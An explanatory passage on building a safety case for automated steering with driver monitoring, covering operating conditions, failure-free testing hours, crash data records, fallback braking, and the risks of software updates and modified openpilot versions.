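The developer first has to define where and when the system may operate. A rule such as "not in dense fog" is of little use unless the car can measure visibility and end automated steering in time. "Motorways only" is easier to enforce with a map, but the map must also account for roadworks. Because the system relies on a monitored driver, the definition should also cover whether the camera can see the driver's face.

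#### Tests in each condition

If a system has no failures in n hours of representative driving, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about

3 / n per hour

To show a failure rate below 0.001 per hour in glare, the developer needs 3,000 failure-free hours in glare. If 2% of ordinary driving is in glare, that takes 150,000 hours of driving. A developer who drives only 3,000 ordinary hours gets about 60 hours of glare. At the rates in the invented example, the steering has a 94% chance of not failing in those 60 hours.

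Driver monitoring is much easier to test than automated steering. If a monitor missed 50% of glances away from the road in glare, a developer could measure that rate to within about ten percentage points by staging 100 such glances, so a track test in low sun would quickly expose the weakness. This is a strong argument for adding direct sun to official tests, which now tend to avoid it because it is hard to reproduce.

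#### Recorded data

After a crash, investigators need to know what each system detected and what the driver did, all on one clock. The record should contain:

- whether the automation was engaged, and not merely powered on
- the steering and brake commands, and the driver's own inputs
- detected vehicles and the confidence of each detection
- the driver's gaze zone and whether the eyes were visible
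- all alerts, and the exact software version

Ford's monitoring unit stored five seconds of gaze data. If a rule adds up distraction over 30 seconds, investigators need a record at least that long, preferably with some time before it. Images of the road and the driver would help them tell whether the system misread an image or the rule was poor, but owners may reasonably object to cabin video on privacy grounds. Storing the video only in the car, and only for the time around a crash, would address most of that concern.

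#### Fallback

The safety case must also cover what happens when neither the car's view of the road nor its driver seems reliable. Stopping immediately in the lane requires little information, but on a motorway it creates the same kind of obstacle that the Ford and comma.ai crashes involved.

Slowing down is often a better first step. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 129 metres to stop from 120 km/h and 69 metres from 80 km/h. The car can slow gradually with its hazard lights on while it tries to wake or alert the driver. Moving to the hard shoulder would be safer still, but it demands more of the steering system when that system's estimated reliability is lowest.

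#### Software updates and modified versions

A new version of a network can fail in different situations from the old one, so evidence about the old version may not apply to it. Suppose an update to the invented system cuts steering failures outside glare from 0.00001 to 0.000001 per hour, but raises them in glare from 0.001 to 0.0012. The average failure rate falls by 16%, so the developer could truthfully report an improvement. But the rate of joint failure with an inattentive driver rises by 15%, because the update makes steering less reliable in glare, where the monitoring is weak.

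A developer can catch this by repeating the tests in each condition before release and sending the update to a small share of cars first. Driver-monitoring updates need the same treatment as steering updates. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage and document software updates, but it does not require a joint test of the two cameras.

Modified versions such as FrogPilot are harder to deal with. comma.ai can test its own releases, but it can't vouch for code that others have changed, and the volunteers who change it rarely have a test track. One remedy would be to let outsiders modify the display and other harmless features while protecting the code that limits steering, brakes the car and monitors the driver. A device could also record which software it is running at every start, so that investigators would know which version was in use after a crash.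 Locking the whole system would also prevent unsafe changes, but it would end the independent inspection that makes openpilot easier to study than its commercial rivals.
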